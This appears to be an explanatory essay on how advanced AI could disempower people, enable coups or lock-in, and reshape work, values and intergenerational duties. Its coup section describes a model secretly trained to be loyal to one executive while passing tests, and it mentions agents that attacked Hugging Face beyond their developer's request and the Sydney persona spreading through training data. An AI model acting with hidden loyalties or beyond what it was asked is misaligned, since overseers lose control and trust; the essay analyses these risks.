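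A city dweller can reliably buy coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because she has earned money to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If AI did the work, most people would lose the wages that pay for this spending. Companies would also let AI choose suppliers and investments, since a firm that waited for human approval would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would see less point in training for work that AI might soon do, so human workers would become even less competitive.

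Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but control a shrinking share of resources, and most economic activity eventually serves purposes that aren't theirs. In absolute disempowerment, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy. For example, a family whose income doubled while food and housing prices rose fourfold could afford only half as much food and housing, although entertainment might be almost free.

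Culture has had a different safeguard because beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. An idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and recommend material, so a harmful idea might one day spread without human believers. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in training data, and people later found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

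*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the other losses start with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics, but the evidence is mixed. Before the 2020 American election, researchers switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and after three months their political attitudes had hardly changed. But three months is short, and a chatbot that someone talks to every day may influence them more than a feed does.

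Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Governments that wanted productive workers built schools, and those that wanted willing soldiers often extended political rights. Even dictators need police officers who obey orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences. It might also detect protests before they began. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, and citizens might need AI to explain those laws to them.

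The healthy parts of a society may not be able to repair the others. Suppose wages collapse and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI profits. People keep their standard of living, but they depend on a government that no longer relies on taxing their wages. Rules against manipulative AI content would give officials more control over what people read. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

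Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such accounts every reaction makes things worse and hardly anyone fights back. He expects the mere prospect of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is a good objection to predictions of a smooth, unnoticed loss of control, since workers threatened by earlier machines rioted and formed unions. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when people have lost little and may see less reason to resist.

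### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Advanced AI would bring in money without them. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government that didn't need educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools.

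Drago and Laine compare this future to states that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the oil money.

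Oman is therefore a problem for the simplest version of the argument. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) includes it among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given its low child mortality. But Oman also shows that people can prosper without much say in how they are governed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such generosity to the rulers' fear of revolt, and a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear one.

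Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) questioned whether it does, using data that go back to 1800. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link appeared only recently. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross point out that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. If that explains the change, the danger comes from rulers having money they don't need to raise from their people, and AI's effect on democracy would depend a lot on who received the profits.

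Most later work supports some effect of oil on democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and also found a negative link, though its strength varied between regions. Existing institutions may explain part of this link. *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus* finds signs of a curse in developing countries when it doesn't control for institutions that already favoured democracy.

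This evidence mostly shows that oil helps dictatorships survive. It is much weaker evidence on whether oil can destroy a democracy. Guyana's oil boom coincided with a crisis in which the government delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept defeat. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude from interviews and other records that oil did not cause the crisis. They blame ethnic division and a winner-take-all electoral system. They also describe established democracies such as Norway as immune to the resource curse. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

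Norway gives us good reason to think that a strong democracy could share the wealth from AI fairly. But only about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, so the state still depends on Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Even Equatorial Guinea's president still needs soldiers. No oil state shows what would happen if a government needed almost no one. Oil also eventually runs out, unlike AI.

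### Seizing power with AI

People could also lose control to a small group, or even one person, using AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this risk in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

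Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators have so far needed other people to keep them in power. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. An AI workforce trained to obey one leader would carry out such an order. A president could replace officials and soldiers with such systems a few at a time, giving efficiency as the reason.

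An executive at an AI company might also secretly train a model to be loyal to him while still passing every ordinary test, and then sell it to the army. If that model helped build its successors, it could make them loyal to him too. Another danger is that a few people get exclusive use of systems far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. This could happen within a single company if AI greatly speeds up its research, as METR thinks has begun to happen at Anthropic. The company's best models might then be many months ahead of anything outsiders could use.

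Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is. For now, a plotter would hesitate to stake his life on AI systems because they don't reliably do what they're asked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did something their developer hadn't asked for. Research that makes AI more obedient removes this obstacle, so reducing the risk of misalignment could increase the risk of a coup unless developers also control whom the systems obey.

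### Why a regime could last

Lock-in happens when a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs becomes very hard for later people to change. Many rulers have tried to achieve it. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. Francisco Franco trained Prince Juan Carlos to continue his dictatorship in Spain. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos became king and supported reform, and Spaniards voted in free elections in 1977.

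Franco had to rely on a successor who could make his own decisions. A future dictator could train an AI system on his wishes and leave it in charge of the police, with orders to prevent any change to the constitution. The system wouldn't grow old, and backup copies would protect it from accidents. It would have no children to favour and no colleagues who might talk it into a compromise. If the system worked as intended, the regime would face no succession crisis and would not depend on human enforcers, who may lose faith in the cause or join a revolt. A dictator might also use new medicine to live much longer.

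Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of collapse can greatly change its chance of lasting for centuries. With a 2% risk each year, a regime has an even chance of lasting 34 years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 500. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance of lasting 500 years would be about 61%. These figures are illustrative, and it would be hard to keep the risk so low. An AI enforcer could misread its instructions or develop aims of its own, and a foreign rival could defeat the regime. World government by one person or group is the most worrying case because it would have no foreign rivals.

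Lock-in could happen without a tyrant. Drago and Laine warn that today's power structures could freeze if ordinary people lost every way of rising in society. Sincere reformers could also make their values permanent, and those values might be wrong. If the British Parliament of 1800 had made its laws permanent, slavery would still be legal in the colonies and no woman could vote.

People born later would bear most of the harm. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for eighty years, more than sixty billion will be born during a regime that lasts five centuries, and none of them will have helped set it up. Its founders may never regret it, and many of their opponents will remember another way of life, but those born later might not know what they had lost.

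### How people might keep control

The simplest reply is that people already own the companies and elect the governments, and the law protects both rights. Retired people show how much votes can do. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. It helps that younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners live among working people whose taxes and labour the state needs, so their success doesn't prove votes would be enough if nobody worked.

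Ownership may be less secure. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders who understand little about an economy run by AI could lose out in the same way. The aristocracy's decline was slow and comfortable, however. The House of Lords could block most legislation until 1911, which suggests that legal privileges can outlast the economic power behind them by several generations, though they can also disappear once other people are strong enough to abolish them.

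Competition between states might stop any single regime from taking over the world. It has often favored governments that treat people well, but it has also favored governments that treat them badly. Drago and Laine describe research by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues on how technology determines which kinds of state survive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later armed whole infantries, and power spread more widely. If armies and economies run by AI beat those that rely on people, competition will push even democracies to hand control to AI. A democracy could refuse on principle, but a less principled state might then conquer it.

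AI could instead strengthen ordinary citizens. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests giving everyone access to very capable AI advisers, which could explain a bill to voters or warn them that a leader was weakening the courts. According to the paper, people are more likely to err by using AI advice too little than by using it too much. With such help, citizens might be able to organise before any government could mislead them.

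Advisers can also weaken the people they help. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes this with a mathematical model. It measures a person's loss as

loss = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

where V(alone) is the value she could have secured without an adviser, judged by her original goals, and E[V(with adviser)] is what she can expect to secure with one. If she could have reached 10 alone and expects 12 with advice, the loss is −2, a gain. Under the model's assumptions, however, she can secure less and less by ignoring the adviser as its influence on her grows. Her goals may be exactly the same as before. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for years still wants to get home but may no longer know the way. A limit on the adviser's influence, imposed from outside, also limits this part of the loss.

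The harm could extend beyond the person taking advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI in practice, points out that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Economically important work would then gradually come to reflect those values less. AI advisers are most likely to help if people can choose between several and none secretly serves its maker or the government.

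### Keeping options open

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a large rise in that share, driven by AI companies, would be a warning sign. Monitoring of this kind could detect a loss of human influence but wouldn't reverse it.

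Governments could require human approval for important decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mainly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries that accepted such costs could also fall behind those that didn't. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Taxing early makes sense even if a tax on income from capital would raise more in the long run, because people can demand more while the state still needs them. Drago and Laine also want developers to build technologies that keep people economically useful, which could help for a while but would stop working if AI became better than people at everything.

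To guard against coups, developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They could also test it for hidden loyalties, though nobody knows whether tests can reliably find a loyalty that a skilled developer has hidden. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted system couldn't control all their weapons. Companies could restrict what even their most senior executives can do with a model. These measures resemble the separation of powers, which people have long used.

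Forethought also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years, because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, is an encouraging precedent. Its founding countries began with an interim agreement, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started to negotiate a permanent agreement after five years, and it took effect four years later. Expiry dates don't guarantee change, though. The US Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers that it had passed as temporary in 2001, and some didn't lapse until 2020. A government that controlled an AI army could ignore the expiry date.

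Space may need similar treatment. The sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed much of it first could turn a short lead into permanent dominance. Forethought proposes delaying large claims until countries agree on how to share the resources. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't make clear which private uses are allowed, and most governments assume that large-scale settlement is very far off, so they don't take the issue seriously.

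A slower transition would give people more time for all of this. Forethought thinks the United States and China might both prefer one, since leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order. It compares a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. One way to slow down is to let a single country or project get so far ahead that it can pause without being overtaken. But that project would then have the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup easier, so Forethought prefers a lead shared among several democracies or a global project. It also warns that many of its ideas could be mistaken or harmful.

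## Would a world that survives the transition be a good one to live in?

Suppose no catastrophe happens, voters still control their governments, and a public fund pays everybody a comfortable income. People born into that world would be healthier and much richer than people today, but they might also find that nobody needs them to do anything.

### Life without necessary work

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* examines such a world, which he calls "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. The first, shallow redundancy, is the loss of jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a leisure culture that teaches them to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation.

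Under deep redundancy, machines would also take over what people do for themselves. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept, or to study if AI could edit a new language straight into their brains.

Bostrom is still fairly hopeful. Intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of purpose, and AI could also give people what he calls artificial purpose by setting them tasks that stretch their abilities. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz would object that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and redundant people couldn't do that. Bostrom replies that people can also orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would give them more opportunities to do so. Hammerton thinks this is a plausible theory of meaning but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories.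 Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure would compensate for how much lost meaning, so we can't tell whether these lives would be better overall.

Chess is a small example of people still enjoying something that computers do better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and today even the best players have no chance against a good program, yet chess is as popular as ever. People play to beat a friend or to improve, and they can still do both. Rules could ban brain editing in such pursuits, as sports already ban doping. But few people build their whole lives around a game. A nurse who learned that her patients would recover just as well without her would lose a sense of being needed that chess couldn't replace.

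### Evidence from people who don't work

Unemployment usually makes people unhappy. When the textile factory closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, though they had far more free time. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. Later surveys in many countries show that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives, and that lost income explains only part of the difference.

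But unemployed people live in a society that expects them to work. A German study found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though their income and daily routine barely changed. Others no longer expected them to work. If much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, a world where nobody works might avoid it.

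Retirement is more encouraging, because life satisfaction mostly holds steady or rises after it, especially among people who chose when to stop working. But retirees can look back on a career, and they generally feel they have earned their pensions. Someone who never had a job would have no career to be proud of and eighty years or more to fill.

Unearned income doesn't seem to ruin people either. More than a decade after winning, Swedes who won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those who won small ones, and most of them kept working. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week, and their mental health improved at first, though the improvement soon faded. The lottery winners and trial recipients could all keep their jobs, so these results are better evidence about the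 effects of extra money than about the effects of being unneeded.

Hereditary aristocrats, many of whom grew up expecting never to earn a living, are perhaps the closest precedent for a world where people don't need to work. Plenty of them seem to have enjoyed that life. But they also had a higher rank than everyone else, which isn't possible for a whole population.

### What Americans think of it

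In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI developers describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports these results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
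| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% of respondents welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. Teslo compares the 20% with the 23% of Americans who told another pollster they wanted the United States to take over Greenland. She concludes that Americans reject even the hopeful version of AI, and that developers are asking them to accept a risk of extinction for a future they don't want.

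The margin of error for a random sample of 2,000 is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain these majorities, but the wording might. "A world without work" could make people think of losing their income, and they might respond more warmly to a question about never having to work for money. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accused Blue Rose of using leading questions and false choices in an earlier AI survey designed to test Democratic messages. ITIF is a think tank with funding from technology companies, and it was criticizing a different questionnaire, but its complaint is still a reason not to read much into the exact percentages.

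A larger Blue Rose survey, described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, makes the finding on work more believable. The firm asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Even among young people and non-voters, the most receptive groups, fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests. The most popular form of ownership was an equal share of the robots for every citizen. Respondents also preferred a government jobs guarantee to a basic income.

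That preference suggests that people want to be useful as well as comfortable. A jobs guarantee might not satisfy them, since someone who knows that a robot could do her job for a few cents may not feel useful. It would work better while people still did some tasks well, such as looking after children or the elderly.

Some answers in the November poll are compatible with wanting a good future with AI. Someone can want humans to make every major decision and still want AI to cure cancer. The 58% who would stop AI from advancing may also be thinking about the risks, or may doubt that ordinary people would benefit.

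### Whose preferences should count?

These are the opinions of people who grew up with work. Most Americans in 1800 lived by farming. If a pollster had described a future in which almost everyone had stopped farming, many people had stopped going to church, and couples could divorce whenever they liked, a large majority would probably have been horrified. Yet few of their descendants would want to go back. On this argument, the poll is poor evidence of how people raised in an automated world would feel about it.

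The opposite answer is that their contentment wouldn't prove much either, since they might not know what they were missing, like the monk raised in a monastery. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, warns that future people could even engineer their children's preferences to make them happy with "tragically mediocre circumstances". If people can be shaped to be satisfied with their world, their satisfaction can't be the only test of it. People alive now also have to live through the transition, and Teslo argues that it is unfair to impose such a change on them without giving them a say.

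Some people would reject an automated world however much its inhabitants liked it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, describes the "humanity forever" view that a great future must have recognisably human values. He contrasts it with the "worthy successor" view, associated with the writer Daniel Faggella, that a great future will be radically different from humanity today.

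These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different questions. People alive today have a strong claim to decide whether to take the risks of the transition and how fast to proceed, but much less authority over what their great-grandchildren should enjoy. The best judges of that would be people who had experienced both kinds of life and could freely choose between them. That is a good reason to let communities keep human work if they want to, as the Amish have kept horses.

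### How a comfortable world could fall short

A world that everyone in it liked might still be far worse than it could have been. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in August 2025. Moorhouse co-wrote two of them.

They measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future" is 1. The best feasible future is one that goes better than 99.99% of possible futures. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, with a 50% chance of each.

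MacAskill offers an example close to his own views. In it, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves 10% of what is possible, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 0.10, as would raising the quality of the surviving futures from 10% to 12.5%. Perfecting those futures without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large as that from certain survival. He admits that improving the long-run future is probably harder than reducing the risks to survival, so he thinks only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

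The 10% could be right even for what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and do almost anything they like, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. That seems absurdly low, but a society can contain a terrible moral error without most people noticing. For most of history, people lived among slavery or the subjugation of women, and even the victims did not always see that these were wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals in miserable conditions. A future society could make similar mistakes in how it divides up space, or in what it thinks makes a life go well. A civilisation of blissful machines, for instance, might be close to ideal for a hedonist but nearly worthless on an objective list theory.

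MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

V is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If five factors are each 0.5, V is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. One low factor is enough to make V low, even when the others are high. With factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02. They compare this to a person who has good friends, a good job and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression.

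In their simulation, each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average future again scores about 3%, and three quarters of futures score below 3.4%. The best future in a thousand scores only 48%, and the average score is about 6.5% of that.

This result depends heavily on assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one big question right would probably do better on the others too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average would be one sixth, or about 17%. If they added up instead of multiplying, so that diversity could partly make up for a lack of freedom, the average would be 50%. The number of factors is also a guess, and with twenty independent factors the average would be about one in a million. Since no factor can be negative, the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction.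 In the discussion thread, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they think them very unlikely.

### Which moral views make good futures rare

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rely only on this model. They call a moral view fussy if it counts very few futures as close to the best possible, and easygoing if it counts many. They then go through several ways of adding up value:

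| How value adds up | Is the view fussy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More resources can always add value in proportion | Yes | A near-best future must use most of the reachable universe in almost exactly the best way |
| There is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Yes | Humanity's contribution is so small that the ceiling makes no practical difference |
| There is a low ceiling on what humanity adds, and good and bad count separately | Yes | A tiny amount of bad outweighs all the good that fits under the ceiling |
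| There is a low ceiling on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | No | Any future with a large enough surplus of good comes close to the ceiling |

On the first kind of view, which includes total utilitarianism, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On the third kind, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half its value if the equivalent of a single star system were bad.

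The fourth kind of view has an odd implication. If a million galaxies of misery were balanced by just enough happiness elsewhere to make the total zero, adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that such views could favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. They conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct.

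But many ordinary outlooks don't fit neatly into this list. Someone might want her family and friends to live well and the rest of the world not to be terrible, and the essays concede in a footnote that this could be an easygoing view. Person-affecting views that count only existing people would also be easygoing, if extra resources can benefit those people only up to a point. The essays also mostly leave out views on which some futures can't be ranked against each other.

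It is hard to know what to do if you are unsure which moral view is right. For example, a safe plan might have a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction, while a gamble has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Either option can be strongly favoured, depending on how the moral views are put on a common scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion from this.

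A low score on their scale can be misleading about the welfare of people born later. Much of the value missing from common-sense utopia is the welfare of people who never exist. On a total view that is an enormous loss, but the hundred billion people who do exist are still wonderfully happy. Moorhouse himself says in the thread that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one could be far better than today's world, and that all its joy would be real.

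### Would people find the right values?

People can still hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether people would come to agree on what is good and then pursue it.

There are some reasons for optimism. Many moral disputes are really disputes about facts, which AI could help settle. AI could also point out errors in people's reasoning. Rich people eventually run out of ways to make themselves happier, so they might spend more on others. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so they could gradually come to control more resources. Most countries have abolished slavery and at least claim to be democracies.

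MacAskill and Moorhouse think these arguments are fairly weak. People with different values agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, disagreements about what to do with them will matter more. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Past changes may also look like progress partly because we hold the values that won. Some past progress came from people who campaigned against their own mistreatment, which animals such as chickens can't do.

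Wealth doesn't seem to make people very generous either. The world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income, although they may give more later in life or when they die.

Their main argument is a dilemma about morality. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. I don't expect complete agreement in either case, but the first half of the dilemma is speculative, since nobody knows how strange the truth would seem.

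AI advice might make matters worse. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter warns that AI could become good at making bad arguments persuasive before it becomes good at philosophy. Developers can train a system to do mathematics by checking its answers, but people disagree about which moral answers are correct. Moorhouse accepts that AI systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear.

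MacAskill and Moorhouse put most of their hope in partial agreement. If some people care about what is truly best and others want something else, they might trade so that each group gets most of what it wants. MacAskill once thought a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1% of what was possible, but arguments like these raised his subjective estimate to 5–10%.

Another commenter, Rafael, argues that if humanity will probably miss the best future anyway, it would do better to make steady improvements than to aim at a distant target. He cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the way to the best possible society may lead away from the nearest good one. Moorhouse hopes that both approaches mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. That is probably true for now, so governments can act on many of these concerns without first agreeing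 on what utopia would be like.

### AI systems that might have welfare

The discussion so far has covered only humans. AI systems that could feel pleasure or pain might one day outnumber people. If they did, human welfare alone would be a poor measure of how well the future had gone.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked about those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that somebody will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median forecast was that if the first one arrives by 2040, digital minds would within five years have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

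The experts disagreed about whether these minds would have good lives, but leaned slightly towards yes. Developers might design them to be happy, or let them change themselves. But companies might also ignore their welfare, and training could cause suffering. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Only 18 of the 67 experts were specialists in the subject.

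Whether advanced AI makes the world better could depend on whether we count the welfare of digital minds. Suppose ten billion people have an average welfare of 10 today, for a total of 100 billion, and AI raises their average to 20, for a total of 200 billion. Now add twenty billion digital minds with an average of −6, meaning that their lives are worse than nothing. The total falls to 80 billion, which is less than today's even though people are twice as well off. If the digital minds had an average of +6 instead, the total would be 320 billion. It would still be 170 billion if average human welfare fell to 5, so a world that was much worse for people could count as an improvement.

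The result is even more sensitive if suffering matters more than happiness. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight. With a weight of 4, an average of only −1.5 for digital minds would bring the total down to 80 billion.

People who don't judge the future by its total wellbeing can ignore some of this. A person-affecting view that counts only those who already exist excludes future digital minds, but it also excludes humans born later. Many people think there is no duty to create happy beings but that it is wrong to create miserable ones. For them, happy digital minds couldn't make up for harm to humans, but suffering ones could still make the future worse.

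Society could easily give digital minds too few rights or too many. If they were property, owners could mistreat or delete them in huge numbers, and developers could design them never to complain, so they wouldn't campaign for better treatment as mistreated humans have done. But if they had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon outvote humans, who could lose control of their future. Protecting digital minds from cruelty without letting them vote might be a reasonable compromise at first, but it would be hard to justify permanently if these minds turned out to be as conscious and capable as people.

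Safety measures could also conflict with the interests of digital minds, since monitoring one or shutting it down might harm it. The experts leaned slightly towards thinking a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, because it would give people time to prepare. But a ban would be hard to enforce, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a computer system feels anything.

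## What do people now alive owe to those born later?

One future can be better than another without anyone having a duty to bring it about. If a rich woman keeps her money instead of giving it to a stranger, the world may be worse, but few people would say she has wronged him. To decide whether people who rush or mishandle the transition to advanced AI would wrong those born later, we need a theory of what one generation owes the next.

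A theory of what we owe future people can't rest on exchange, because people alive in 2150 will never be able to repay or punish anyone alive today. *Sustainable AI and Intergenerational Justice* (Halsband, 2022) lists this one-sided power among the features that distinguish relations between generations, along with uncertainty about what future people will want. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people born later will have rights once they exist, and what we do now can violate them. For example, a man who hides a bomb in a school and sets it to explode in twenty years surely wrongs the pupils it kills, even though none of them had been born when he hid it. This example counts against the view of some philosophers that future people have no rights against us because they can neither demand nor waive anything.

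### Savings, sufficiency and inheritance

John Rawls gave the first systematic theory of what people owe to later generations in 1971. He imagined people choosing rules for their society without knowing their own place in it, or even which generation they belonged to. They would choose to save something, since they might live late and otherwise inherit nothing, but not at a crushing rate, since they might live early. At first Rawls had to assume that these people cared about their descendants. He later replaced that assumption with a requirement that they pick a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

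Under the resulting just savings principle, people must save for their successors until society can support just institutions. After that, they need only preserve those institutions and pass on at least the equivalent of what they received. A rich democracy with just institutions therefore owes its descendants working courts and elections, but not advanced AI or further economic growth. An AI transition that made everyone ten times richer but let a small group seize power would violate Rawls's principle.

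Sufficiency theories require us to leave later people enough for a decent life, which philosophers usually define by basic needs or by what people are able to do and be. Stricter versions give absolute priority to anyone below that level, while more moderate ones give their claims extra weight. Critics object that any such level is arbitrary. If it is set at 8 on the welfare scale used earlier, raising someone from 7.9 to 8.1 could matter more than raising someone else from 9 to 20.

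Other theorists say that we should leave at least as much as we inherited. Whether we do depends on which gains can make up for which losses. Halsband describes a dispute between people who think technology can make up for lost natural resources and people who deny it. AI raises the same question about things other than nature. If our descendants inherit far more wealth than we did but a hotter climate and no real vote, someone has to decide whether the wealth makes up for the climate and the lack of a vote.

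### The longtermist case

Utilitarians ask for much more, because they think people should do as much good as they can. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley) adds that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, most of the good anyone can do may lie there. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) concludes that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

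According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, if humanity has even a 0.1% chance of surviving for another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, we should expect 100 trillion future lives. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, ten billion times as many, because people might settle space or create digital minds. They multiply their estimate by the reductions in extinction risk that money could buy. The last column below repeats the calculation with only 100 trillion future lives.

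| Use of money | Cut in extinction risk over a century | Lives saved per $100, with 10²⁴ future lives | Lives saved per $100, with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids ($1.2 billion) | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics ($250 billion) | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 0.02 |
| Best charities for people alive now | None counted | 0.025 | 0.025 |

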